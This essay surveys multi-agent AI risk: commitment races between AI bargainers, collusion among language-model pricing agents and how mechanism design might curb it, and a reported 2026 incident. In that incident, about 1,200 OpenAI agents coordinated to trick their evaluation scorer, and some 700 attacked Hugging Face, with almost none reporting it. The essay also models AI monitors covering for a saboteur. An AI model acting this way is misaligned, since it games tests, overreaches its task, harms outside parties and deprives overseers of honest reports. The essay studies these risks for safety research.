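In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a car that the seller would part with for 15,000. The buyer signs an enforceable contract to pay a friend 5,000 if he ever gives more than 15,500 for the car. Any higher price would cost him over 20,000 in total, so the seller can take 15,500 or keep the car. But the seller may meanwhile have signed a contract that penalises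 her for accepting less than 19,500. Then no price is acceptable to both, even though they would both have gained from a sale without the contracts. The economist Rohan Dutta also attributes the power to commit to the cost of breaking a commitment, and notes that commitments to aggressive demands are one explanation for strikes, lockouts and wars.

*The Commitment Races problem* (2019), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, applies the idea to AGI. It considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat. Concern for reputation usually discourages giving in, since a child who hands over lunch money today can expect to lose more tomorrow. But if the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters too little, an agent that commits first can dictate terms to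 one that commits later. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought enough, even though both would benefit from thinking longer.

Kokotajlo expects AI to make such commitments easier. People can rarely bind themselves for life at will, but an AI could by changing its own code. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to any threat she liked.

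Whether an AI counts as committing first depends on what the other AI knows when it commits, rather than on the date. If Alice's AI bound itself in secret last year and Bob's AI binds itself today without knowing, neither commitment has influenced the other, and both AIs are bound by what they committed to.

### How often two racing agents clash

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before seeing what the other has done. The payoffs below list Alice's AI first and assume that the resource is worth 100 and that a clash destroys all of it.

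| | Bob's AI stays free | Bob's AI binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's AI stays free | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Alice's AI binds itself | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If both know which of them moves first, the first mover gets 60, the other settles for 40, and nothing goes wrong. The danger comes from not knowing. Suppose Bob's AI binds itself with probability q. Alice's AI then expects:

- 60(1 − q) if it binds itself
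- 50(1 − q) + 40q if it stays free

If one of these expected payoffs is larger, Alice's AI should always choose the option that gives it. It will leave the choice to chance only if they are equal, that is, when 60 − 60q = 50 − 10q, which gives q = 0.2. When both AIs bind themselves with probability 0.2, neither can gain by changing its own behaviour, so this is a Nash equilibrium. They clash with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

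For any demand d between 50 and 100, the condition is:

d(1 − q) = 50(1 − q) + (100 − d)q

The term −dq appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

q = (d − 50)/50

| Demand | Chance that each AI binds itself | Chance of a clash | Each AI expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10% | 1% | 49.5 |
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Both AIs are worse off because they can bind themselves, since otherwise they would get 50 each. The chance of a clash rises with the square of the amount demanded beyond an even split, so halving that excess prevents three-quarters of clashes. A norm that kept demands moderate would therefore do a lot of good even if agents kept racing to commit.

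These figures aren't forecasts, because they assume that each AI correctly guesses how likely the other is to bind itself. In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni doubts that real agents would. They could choose from a vast range of commitments, and each has a reason to choose before it knows what the other has done. Suppose the demands are 60 and each AI thinks the other has only a 10% chance of binding itself. Binding is then worth 54 and staying free 49, so both bind themselves and a clash is certain. If each thinks the chance is 30%, neither binds itself, so they don't clash.

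### Promises to back down and programs that read each other

An obvious remedy is a conditional commitment, in which each AI demands 60 but withdraws the demand if it verifies that the other has made an incompatible one. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, an AI might reject this, because an opponent that knows it will withdraw can exploit it by demanding a lot.

Such a promise achieves little in this game. Suppose the two AIs split the resource equally if both withdraw. An AI that commits conditionally then gets 60 against one that stays free, 50 against one that also commits conditionally, and 40 against one that commits unconditionally. This is never worse than staying free, so neither AI will stay free. They still have to choose between a conditional and an unconditional commitment, and the payoffs of that choice are the same as in the first table. Each AI therefore commits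 unconditionally 20% of the time, and 4% of encounters still end in a clash.

Programs that can read each other's code offer a better solution. Both AIs could submit a program that accepts 50 if the other program is identical, and otherwise demands 60 and never backs down. They would split the resource equally, and neither could gain by submitting a different program, because it would get at most 40. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who formalised games of this kind in 2004, called such a result a program equilibrium.

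But the same method can support other divisions. If Alice's program insists on 70 and fights any program that won't accept 30, Bob's best reply is to accept 30. The AIs may then race to commit first, so that the other has to adapt. A program that recognises only exact copies of itself would also fight one with the same purpose but a slightly different line of code.

Even agents that want no more than a fair share can end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that change themselves to punish bullies severely. Years later they meet and discover that they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Their commitments lock them into all-out war.

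Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 machines, and Alice can use all of them but Bob can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two-thirds of the most they could use, so Alice gets 67 and Bob gets 33. If Alice's AGI has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob's to the Nash solution, together they demand 117 machines.

DiGiovanni adds that opponents can penalise flexibility. Alice's program might demand more from any program that lowers its demands in a conflict, and if Bob foresees this, he may submit a rigid program. Renegotiation after a clash avoids this problem because an opponent that raises its demands loses the fallback.

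### Verifying sooner and committing later

The two AIs in the example clash because verification takes time. Suppose each becomes able to bind itself at a random moment within 100 days, and does so unless it has already verified that the other has. They clash 19% of the time if verification takes ten days, and 2% of the time if it takes one. But faster verification also makes an early commitment more effective, because the other side learns of it in time to yield. If both AIs therefore hurry and become ready within the same ten days, they again clash 19% of the time, even with one-day verification.

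An agent might also choose not to learn what others have committed to. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes agents that can open or close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. Alice's AI might close its channel while it develops a better bargaining program, to show Bob's AI that committing early would not influence it. This is risky because Bob's AI might do the same, and then each would choose its commitments without knowing the other's.

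Looking can also lead to a worse deal. Suppose Alice's program demands 50 from an opponent that committed without looking and 80 from one that looked first, since an opponent that looks probably intends to adapt. If Bob's AI looks, it gets 20. Committing to 50 without looking gets it 50 if it has guessed Alice's program correctly and nothing if she demands more. So it should avoid looking if it is more than 40% confident in its guess. DiGiovanni points out that Alice can do this without writing the rule in advance, by monitoring the server where her opponent would check and locking in a high demand as soon as it does.

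Agents could instead postpone irreversible commitments until they understand the situation better. DiGiovanni's model allows for partial commitments in the meantime, such as a published norm of impartial bargaining or a successor with a surrogate goal. But someone else may commit first while they wait. In the race with demands of 60, an AI known to wait gets 40, although it could expect 48 from racing. It gives up 8 to remove a 4% risk of a clash. With demands of 80, it gets 20 instead of 32, so it gives up 12 to remove a 36% risk. Each unit it gives up therefore removes six times as much risk when demands are 80.

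A shared registry could prevent the losses from incompatible commitments by holding every commitment for a trial period and cancelling any that conflict. Two AIs that each tried to demand 60 out of 100 would then end up with 50 each. But the registry would work only if neither AI could make binding commitments outside it, and rival states would want to keep that option.

A rule against all early commitments could also prevent good agreements. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit everyone only while all parties are uncertain about the future. For instance, two countries that don't know which of them will lead in AI might agree to share the gains, but once one is clearly ahead, it has little reason to sign.

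### Updateless decision theory

An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. If Bob's AI had a policy of rejecting unfair demands, it would reject an unfair demand from Alice's AI even after learning that Alice's AI had committed to it. Alice's AI would gain nothing by committing first, so the AIs would seem to have no reason to race.

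Kokotajlo argues that the theory may instead speed up the race. Adopting it is like making many commitments at once, so an agent has a reason to adopt it before learning anything that would weaken its position. No real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it also has to decide how long to think before it commits, and it is under the same pressure to stop early. Kokotajlo resolved to follow the theory when he first heard of it, and he is now glad that he had no way of binding himself to it.

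A shared decision theory would not ensure compatible demands either. DiGiovanni argues that agents with the same theory may still model the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their reasoning, so neither can assume that the other will decide as it does. Even agents that reason alike could clash. If both start out believing that most opponents yield, each can follow the theory faithfully and commit to demanding 60.

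### What is known about current models

There is very little evidence on how today's models handle commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda includes plans to test whether models endorse hasty irreversible commitments, including ones a user asks for, and whether they are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. The tests might begin with simple conversations and progress to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents.

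DiGiovanni warns that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and that it is uncertain how far the results will apply to future systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) includes the guide to running the tests in its 2026 publication list, but no results from the first round. CLR's impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns a narrower skill than deciding when to commit.

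Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence by comparing 216 people, several leading language models and a set of Bayesian agents, which revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, in the same multi-player bargaining games. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals, which other players often rejected, but they gained the most. The language models tended to make cautious, generous proposals, which other models usually accepted. People made proposals that followed norms of fairness. These were rejected more often than the models' proposals, but people did about as well overall as the models.

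These results concern bargaining style, not binding commitments. If models do tend to concede, that is only partly reassuring, because a binding commitment is most advantageous against an opponent that never makes one. A firm that expects its suppliers' agents to concede has a reason to give its own agent a rigid instruction. If the suppliers do the same, two accommodating models may fail to reach a deal. Tests of the models' own inclinations would miss this danger, because the commitments would come from the models' owners.

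### Whether capable agents would see the trap

On the sceptical view, a superintelligence would not need to hurry. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an agent only needs to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, so it can think for as long as it likes before looking. Two superintelligences that both thought carefully would choose demands that nearly matched.

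Graded punishment is a proposed way to deal with small mismatches. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above the remaining 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The more one side loses, the more it destroys of the other's share, until both have 47% and 6% of the pie is wasted instead of all of it. Under the same rule, two demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%.

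But milder clashes also make agents more willing to risk one. If a clash leaves each AI with 20 instead of nothing, the condition for equilibrium becomes:

60(1 − q) + 20q = 50(1 − q) + 40q

Each AI then binds itself with probability one-third instead of one-fifth, so clashes occur 11% of the time instead of 4%. Each AI's expected payoff falls from 48 to 46.7.

Within days of publishing the argument, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in it. A careful agent seems to gain by making an exception and yielding to any opponent that committed itself before it could have known of the exception. Yielding doesn't encourage these opponents, because they weren't responding to the exception. But if careful agents yield to opponents that commit without thinking, agents gain by committing without thinking. One reader replied that an agent can refuse to yield, to punish the opponent's earlier decision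 to become rigid, but this deters only opponents that can foresee the refusal.

Kokotajlo considers a related objection, that an AGI would surely see the disaster coming and choose a better commitment. He answers that the pressure to commit early may affect an agent before it is wise enough to resist. Others might say that an agent foolish enough to fall for this would fall for many similar arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

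DiGiovanni also doubts that agents could learn to predict each other from their past behaviour. Bob's earlier choices depended on what he believed about others at the time, and the stakes may have been much lower, so Alice can't be sure what those choices imply about the present dispute.

The sceptics are most convincing about mature superintelligences that have time to think, and much less convincing about the first systems able to make binding commitments or about people who give their AI systems rigid instructions. Kokotajlo himself is unsure that commitment races are a big problem, though he wouldn't be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to matter more than solving alignment.

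### Commitment races on the three grounds

The closest near-term example is two firms whose agents negotiate contracts under fixed instructions. With demands of 60, a race would cost the firms an average of 4% of what they could gain by trading. But a manager can usually change an instruction the next morning, and a penalty clause puts a price on leaving a contract. A firm that can pay 5 to back down and get 40 from the deal won't let the deal collapse. Firms also have their own incentive to prevent such losses, so the direct near-term case for this research is weak. Researchers could still learn from commercial negotiations, which are numerous enough to show how often agents bind themselves and what happens when demands clash.

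Automated retaliation is far more dangerous, because it deters best when nobody can call it off. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists great-power conflict and AI "flash wars" among the possible results of failed bargaining. Suppose two nuclear-armed states each put an AI system in charge of retaliating if the other crosses a certain line, and each sets its line before learning the other's. If, for illustration, one clash in ten killed everyone, a race with demands of 80 would carry a 3.6% risk of extinction, compared with 0.4% for demands of 60.

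Someone focused on extinction should also like graded punishment more than its average payoffs suggest. Graded punishment makes clashes more frequent, but if humanity survives them all, the risk of losing everything disappears. The same person should usually want a state to wait and accept 40, unless its rival demands permanent control of the world.

On the upside-focused ground, commitment races matter because they can waste resources. Two groups' AI systems might claim distant galaxies before either can verify what the other has claimed, and a clash would waste resources that both could have used. But waiting leaves more resources to the other side, so whether it is better depends on how well that side would use them. Suppose each unit of resources is worth 1 if Alice's group controls it and v if Bob's group does. With demands of 60, the expected value is 48 + 48v if both race and 40 +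 60v if Alice's group waits, so waiting is better only if v is more than two-thirds. With demands of 80, the figures are 32 + 32v and 20 + 80v, so waiting is better if v is more than a quarter.

The threshold falls if clashes do harm that neither AI takes into account. Suppose the demands are 60 and a clash does as much harm as the whole resource could do good. Waiting is then better if v is more than one-third. If a clash does more than twice that much harm, waiting is better even if Bob's group would waste everything it got. Kokotajlo imagines an AI with good values getting into so many fights with other value systems that people would wish they had built one that cared only about paperclips.

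Research may also do little to change the outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda cites broad commitment race dynamics as an example of something hard to influence reliably, and the game suggests one reason. Suppose that, with demands of 60, a developer trains Alice's AI to bind itself only 10% of the time instead of 20%. If Bob's AI learns of this, it should always bind itself, which raises the clash rate from 4% to 10%. Training one side reduces clashes only if that side then binds itself less than 4% of the time. If both sides kept to 10%, the clash rate would be 1%, but rival developers would have to train their systems in the same way and prove to each other that they had done so.

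## Mechanism design against collusion between AI agents

AI agents can do harm by failing to agree, as when they race to commit, but also by colluding. Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents at the expense of a third party, such as a customer who pays an inflated price or an overseer who gets a false report. Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested agents produce the outcome the designer wants. Such rules can make collusion unprofitable or hard to sustain.

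### How two sellers keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and customers always buy from the cheaper one. If the firms set prices only once, each would undercut the other until neither made a profit. But they set prices again every day. If both charge what a monopolist would, they split the monopoly profit π equally. Either could cut its price slightly and take almost all of π for one day, but the other could then sell at cost from the next day on, leaving both with no profit. The firms can keep prices high without ever discussing it, as long as each expects a price cut to start a price war.

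Whether that fear keeps prices high depends on how much the firms care about later profits. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of a dollar earned in the next period. A firm that keeps its price high earns π/2 in every period, which is worth (π/2)/(1 − δ) today. A firm that undercuts earns π once. Collusion therefore holds if:

(π/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1/2

Now suppose a regulator detects the collusion with probability d in each period and fines each firm F. The firms can carry on after paying, and a firm that undercuts escapes the fine. Colluding then earns each firm π/2 − dF per period, and the condition becomes:

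δ ≥ 1/2 + dF/π

If π is 100, d is 0.1 and F is 200, the expected fine is 20 per period and δ must be at least 0.7. Firms that meet the condition can keep prices high, but they could also compete forever, because neither gains by raising its price alone.

In practice, F is often zero. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that collusion legally requires an agreement, so firms and their algorithms may generally keep prices high as long as they don't communicate. The algorithmic pricing cases that have reached American courts fit this requirement. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then programmed their software to charge those prices.

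### What a designer can change

Fines are only one way to raise the minimum δ. The table shows what several other changes would do in the same game, with π at 100.

| Change to the game | Collusion holds if δ is at least |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| An expected fine of 20 per period | 0.7 |
| The same fine, plus a reward of 50 for a firm that undercuts and reports its rival | 0.8 |
| A firm notices a rival's price cut only after two periods | 0.71 |
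| A third firm enters the market | 0.67 |
| In each period, a firm has a one-in-four chance of facing a new rival that doesn't know its past | 0.67 |

The delay in noticing a price cut lets the firm that undercuts take the whole profit for two rounds before the price war begins. A marketplace could create such a delay by hiding sellers' recent prices from one another, although customers would still have to see them. Changing partners also weakens punishment, because a firm that has just undercut one rival may next meet another that has no reason to retaliate.

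Sellers that change their prices often easily exceed all these thresholds. A firm that sets prices daily and discounts profits by 5% a year has a δ above 0.999. Even at 0.99, the expected fine would have to exceed 49 to deter collusion, when each firm earns 50 by colluding. A regulator with a 10% chance of detecting collusion would have to fine each firm more than 490. If the expected fine stayed at 20, the reward for reporting would have to exceed 2,900. Moderate penalties should therefore do little to deter collusion among patient sellers, unless the designer also limits what those sellers can see or remember.

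The form of the penalty also matters. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a cartel sets its prices while an antitrust authority may be watching. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price the cartel eventually settles on. Fixed fines alone don't change that price, because the fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges.

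Cartel law often lets the first conspirator to confess go free. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes applying this rule to AI agents. The first agent to abandon a collusive arrangement and hand over its records would escape any penalty and keep or improve its payoff, while later or incomplete reports would earn less. Each agent would then have to consider that its partners might report it. This works only if agents care about the reward and someone checks their reports. Without such checks, agents might invent collusion, or start it in order to report it.

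### Learning algorithms and German petrol stations

Emilio Calvano and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence of collusion between pricing programs in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning, in which a program estimates from experience how much each action will earn and occasionally tries one at random. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. To find out how the programs kept prices high, the researchers forced one to cut its price, and the others retaliated.

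Many economists doubted that this would happen in real markets, because the programs needed about a million steps to settle on high prices, which would take 114 years at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) weakens this objection by reporting that more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in some runs. There are still other reasons for doubt. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and that in one study collusion broke down when programs moved to a market they had not trained in.

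Evidence from real prices comes from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when stations adopted it. *Learning to Charge More* reports their finding that margins rose only in markets with more than one station. If the software had only been better at judging what motorists would pay, stations without local rivals should have benefited too. This suggests that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show whether the algorithms learned to punish price cuts.

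### Language models that set prices

A large language model needs no training period in the market where it sets prices, so the objection about slow learning doesn't apply to it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a simulated market much like Calvano's. Each agent set a price in each of 300 periods. It saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through prices, and nobody told them their competitor was a machine.

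Both agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit. In half of the 42 runs, their prompts also included an instruction not to undermine profitability. In the other half, the prompts included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level under both prompts, but much higher under the one about profitability, where total profits came close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could easily write either prompt without intending to collude.

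The agents' notes suggest a reason. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. Across 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039 on a product that cost 1 to make. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. The difference must come from the sentences' content, since the replacement procedure was the same in both cases.

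Retaliation was much milder than the endless price war in the two-firm game. When one agent cut its price by 1, the other's next price was lower by about 0.10 under the prompt about profitability and 0.02 under the other prompt. Instructions to discount future profits didn't remove the effect, although in theory impatient sellers should find it harder to collude. The discount-factor condition is therefore a poor description of how these agents reason, though it is still a useful guide to which rules might help.

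The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) simulated a different kind of market, where firms choose quantities of several goods, and found that language models divided the goods between them instead of competing for each one. Real markets are more complex than either simulation, and neither study shows how often firms' agents collude in practice. But Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun using generative AI in pricing.

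### Rules that brought prices down

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and compared three ways of reducing prices. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty, modelled on Harrington's damages, that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The third was an extra seller that chose prices at random around the old competitive level.

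The table gives the results for agents with the prompt about profitability. On the collusion index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Without the additional seller, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.93. With the additional seller, the competitive price fell to about 1.38.

| Rule | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
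|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty that grows with the overcharge | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Additional seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty worked even though nobody told the agents about it. They saw only that their profits had fallen, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they suspected a regulator. By the last 50 periods, the penalty took less than 5% of their profits, because they had already lowered their prices.

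The results are preliminary, as Garra acknowledges, because they come from one model and seven runs for each prompt and rule. The penalty also depended on knowing the competitive and monopoly prices. Garra could calculate these from the simulated market's demand formula, but an authority investigating petrol stations would have to estimate them, and firms would dispute the estimates. Adding a seller requires no such estimate, but it increases ordinary competition as well as disrupting collusion, and a regulator can't create a new firm whenever two others price too high.

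*Sticky Collusion* (2026) gives a reason to act before collusion starts. In its experiments, language-model agents that had begun colluding for a reward continued after the reward ended, even when the researchers told them it had ended. When the researchers replaced one of the agents while the reward was still available, the remaining agent resumed colluding with newcomers, including those that ran on different models. The collusion ended when the researchers wiped the agents' memory or made it possible for the agents to satisfy the rule they were under. Wiping only part of the memory often failed.

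The partner-swapping row in the earlier table therefore looks too optimistic for language models. In the two-firm game, a new rival weakens collusion because it doesn't know what happened before. In the experiment, the old agent remembered how to collude and brought the newcomer into it. A company could wipe its agents' memory regularly, but they would also lose anything useful they had learned.

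### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents coordinated against the people who were supposed to be in charge of them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

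Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to contact one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, so they worked together on ways to trick the program that would score them. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to try to learn how the scoring worked. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back for that reason.

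SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* calls this collusion. The agents certainly coordinated at the expense of OpenAI, which wanted honest test results, and of Hugging Face. But by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, they had not found a general way to trick the scorer, and many had stopped running before they could submit an answer. Their purpose fits the definition, but the investigators did not establish that the agents benefited.

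Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to free-ride and very few explicit trades. Agents usually shared discoveries without asking for anything in return. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and the agents organising these experiments looked for volunteers that had little time left. This behaviour doesn't fit the theory of the two-firm game, in which a firm about to leave the market has no reason to keep cooperating because nobody can punish it later.

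Self-interest explains some of this. Several volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing, so they had little to lose. Others came under pressure. When one agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, another urged it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of agents. But many also wrote that they wanted to help their "peers". They had good reason to use the word, because most were copies of the same unreleased model. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

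Fines and rewards for reporting may do little to divide a group like this. They give each member a private reason to betray the others, but a member whose goal is the group's success may not respond to private incentives. Better isolation would have helped more, since the agents could not have coordinated without a way to communicate. Giving them tasks they could complete might also have helped more, since the collusion in *Sticky Collusion* ended when agents became able to satisfy their rule.

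An easy way to report misconduct might also have helped. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person or reporting the activity outside the group. None did so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it, although they didn't look for one. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1% chance of telling someone, the chance that all would stay silent would have been less than one in 100,000. So either the chance was far lower than 1%, or the agents' decisions were not independent.

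These findings are somewhat uncertain. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents, and couldn't run experiments on the model mainly responsible.

### Telling cooperation from collusion

On their message board, the agents divided up work, asked for consent and vetoed one another's plans. A company running a team of agents on a legitimate project would want them to have the same skills. One veto prevented some harm. An agent proposed using a stolen email account to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would manipulate a real person.

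The two-firm game illustrates Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's concern that AI systems that are better at cooperating could also be better at colluding. Quick detection of breaches makes a peace treaty between two states more likely to last, but it also helps firms collude. If two firms can quickly detect a price cut, the minimum δ needed to keep prices high falls from 0.71 to 0.5. Programs that read each other's code could help keep two armies at peace, but they could also keep prices high even if they met only once, because each could check in advance that the other would not undercut it.

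Suppose that training AI systems to make credible promises lowers the chance of a war that kills everyone from 3% to 1%, but raises the chance that they collude to take permanent control from 1% to 4%. For someone focused on extinction, the total risk rises from 4% to 5%. The training is worthwhile only if designers can keep the chance of a joint takeover below 3%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either effect.

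An obvious way to distinguish collusion from beneficial cooperation is to ask how a deal affects outsiders. A peace treaty between two AI systems usually helps bystanders, while a price cartel hurts customers. This requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without coordination. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against treating every high price set by an algorithm as collusion, which in the narrow sense means that the firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices up. A single badly designed algorithm can also charge too much.

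Calvano's forced price cut comes closer to identifying the cause. A regulator could make one agent deviate and see how the others respond. If they punish it for offering customers a better deal, they are probably colluding, whereas punishing it for ignoring a safety rule is useful enforcement. The test would miss some cases, because *Learning to Charge More* reports that Q-learning firms can also get stuck at high prices without using punishment to sustain them.

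Hartline and colleagues (2024) propose a statistical audit that would not require intervening in the market. A regulator would use the data that a pricing algorithm collects to check whether the algorithm's choices were plausible for a non-colluding seller. The audit would rely less on what firms say about their software, which is an advantage because firms may not know what the software is doing. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not.

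Reading an agent's reasoning is more informative than asking it for assurances. The trials with replaced notes show that what the pricing agents wrote affected what they charged, and the Hugging Face investigators learned most of what they know about motives from the agents' written reasoning. But if an overseer penalises agents for writing about price wars, the agents may still avoid price cuts and just not write down why.

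Developers can also define in advance which agents may communicate, about what, and where people can read the messages. Any other channel would then be suspicious, whatever the agents used it for. The Hugging Face agents would have broken this rule as soon as they exchanged messages, before anyone had to decide whether a particular message was harmful. However, the rule would not stop pricing agents from colluding, because they can signal to each other through public prices.

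### Who has reason to prevent collusion

The near-term case for this research is stronger than for work on surrogate goals or commitment races. In Garra's market without any rule, customers of the agents given the profitability prompt paid 17% more than the competitive price. Real firms that profit from such prices have no reason to correct them, and the law gives customers little protection if the firms' agents never communicate. If algorithms raised prices by even 1% in a market worth $10 billion a year, customers would lose up to $100 million a year.

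Competition authorities and many economists already work on the problem, so another researcher may make less difference than in a field with few people. The largest gaps are in rules that don't require knowing the competitive price and in tests with several current models at once.

Security is a separate near-term reason for this work. The Hugging Face attack harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) raises the possibility that similar groups of agents could attack banks, hospitals or utilities faster than human hackers could. That is speculation, but the incident shows that separate agents can organise themselves within days. Unlike a firm with a profitable pricing agent, an AI developer has strong reasons to prevent such attacks, since they damage its own systems and reputation.

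For extinction risk, the main danger is AI systems that cover for one another. Developers can't review everything their agents do, so they increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems. Suppose three monitors each have a 10% chance of missing an attempt at sabotage. If they err independently, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance that the monitors all cover for the saboteur, the chance that the attempt goes unreported rises to 5.1%. Adding a fourth monitor would barely change this figure, while halving the chance of collusion would cut it to 2.6%.

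The Hugging Face investigation had this weakness, because Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an incident in which other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part. They acknowledge that they would have struggled to tell if it had misled them, though they report no sign that it did. Research on pricing will only partly help, because monitors that share a goal with the systems they inspect may cooperate with them without threats or rewards. Experiments on whether models report their own copies would be more relevant to extinction than further studies of simulated shops.

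From an upside-focused view, collusion can do great damage without killing anyone or taking control from everyone. AI systems that advise governments on how to divide the resources of space could favour one another's principals at everybody else's expense. Like successful extortion, this could move resources to people who use them for nothing of value, and the size of that loss doesn't depend on how heavily one weighs bad things against good ones.

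The case for this research therefore depends little on how much weight someone gives to suffering. Someone with the strictest suffering-focused view may even find it less urgent than other people do, because colluding systems are not carrying out threats against one another, and the resources they divert matter on that view only if the transfer leads to more suffering.

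## Managing escalation when AI systems advise or act in crises

In a military crisis, the danger is that AI systems mistake each other's intentions, or respond so fast that nobody can correct the mistake. Neither requires the systems to work together, as collusion does. Governments managed escalation long before AI, so the relevant questions are how AI changes the problem and which of those changes research can affect.

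### How a crisis grows

Imagine that country A's patrol ships lose their satellite link near the coast of country B. A crisis could develop in four steps:

1. An ambiguous act: the link may have failed, or B may have jammed it.
2. A reading of intent: A's officers recall that B held a naval exercise last week and conclude that B is about to seize a disputed island.
3. A response: A sends aircraft to protect its ships, and B sees aircraft approaching its coast.
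4. Less time to decide: B's commanders had hours to think about the ships, but they have only minutes to think about the aircraft.

Whatever B does next is another ambiguous act for A to interpret, and the steps repeat. This can lead to war without either side wanting one, if each responds a little more strongly than the other's last act deserved, whether because it misread the act or because it wanted to be safe.

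A calculation shows why speed matters. If each response is r times as strong as the act it answers, then after n responses the crisis is rⁿ times as intense as when it began. The table shows the result if senior officials need six hours to step in.

| Strength of each response (r) | One response an hour | One every 30 minutes | One every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 31 |
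| 1.2 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 709 |

Real crises don't grow this smoothly, but the pattern shows that speed is dangerous only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, faster exchanges end the crisis sooner. Research can help by lowering r or by getting people involved after fewer exchanges.

### Where AI enters

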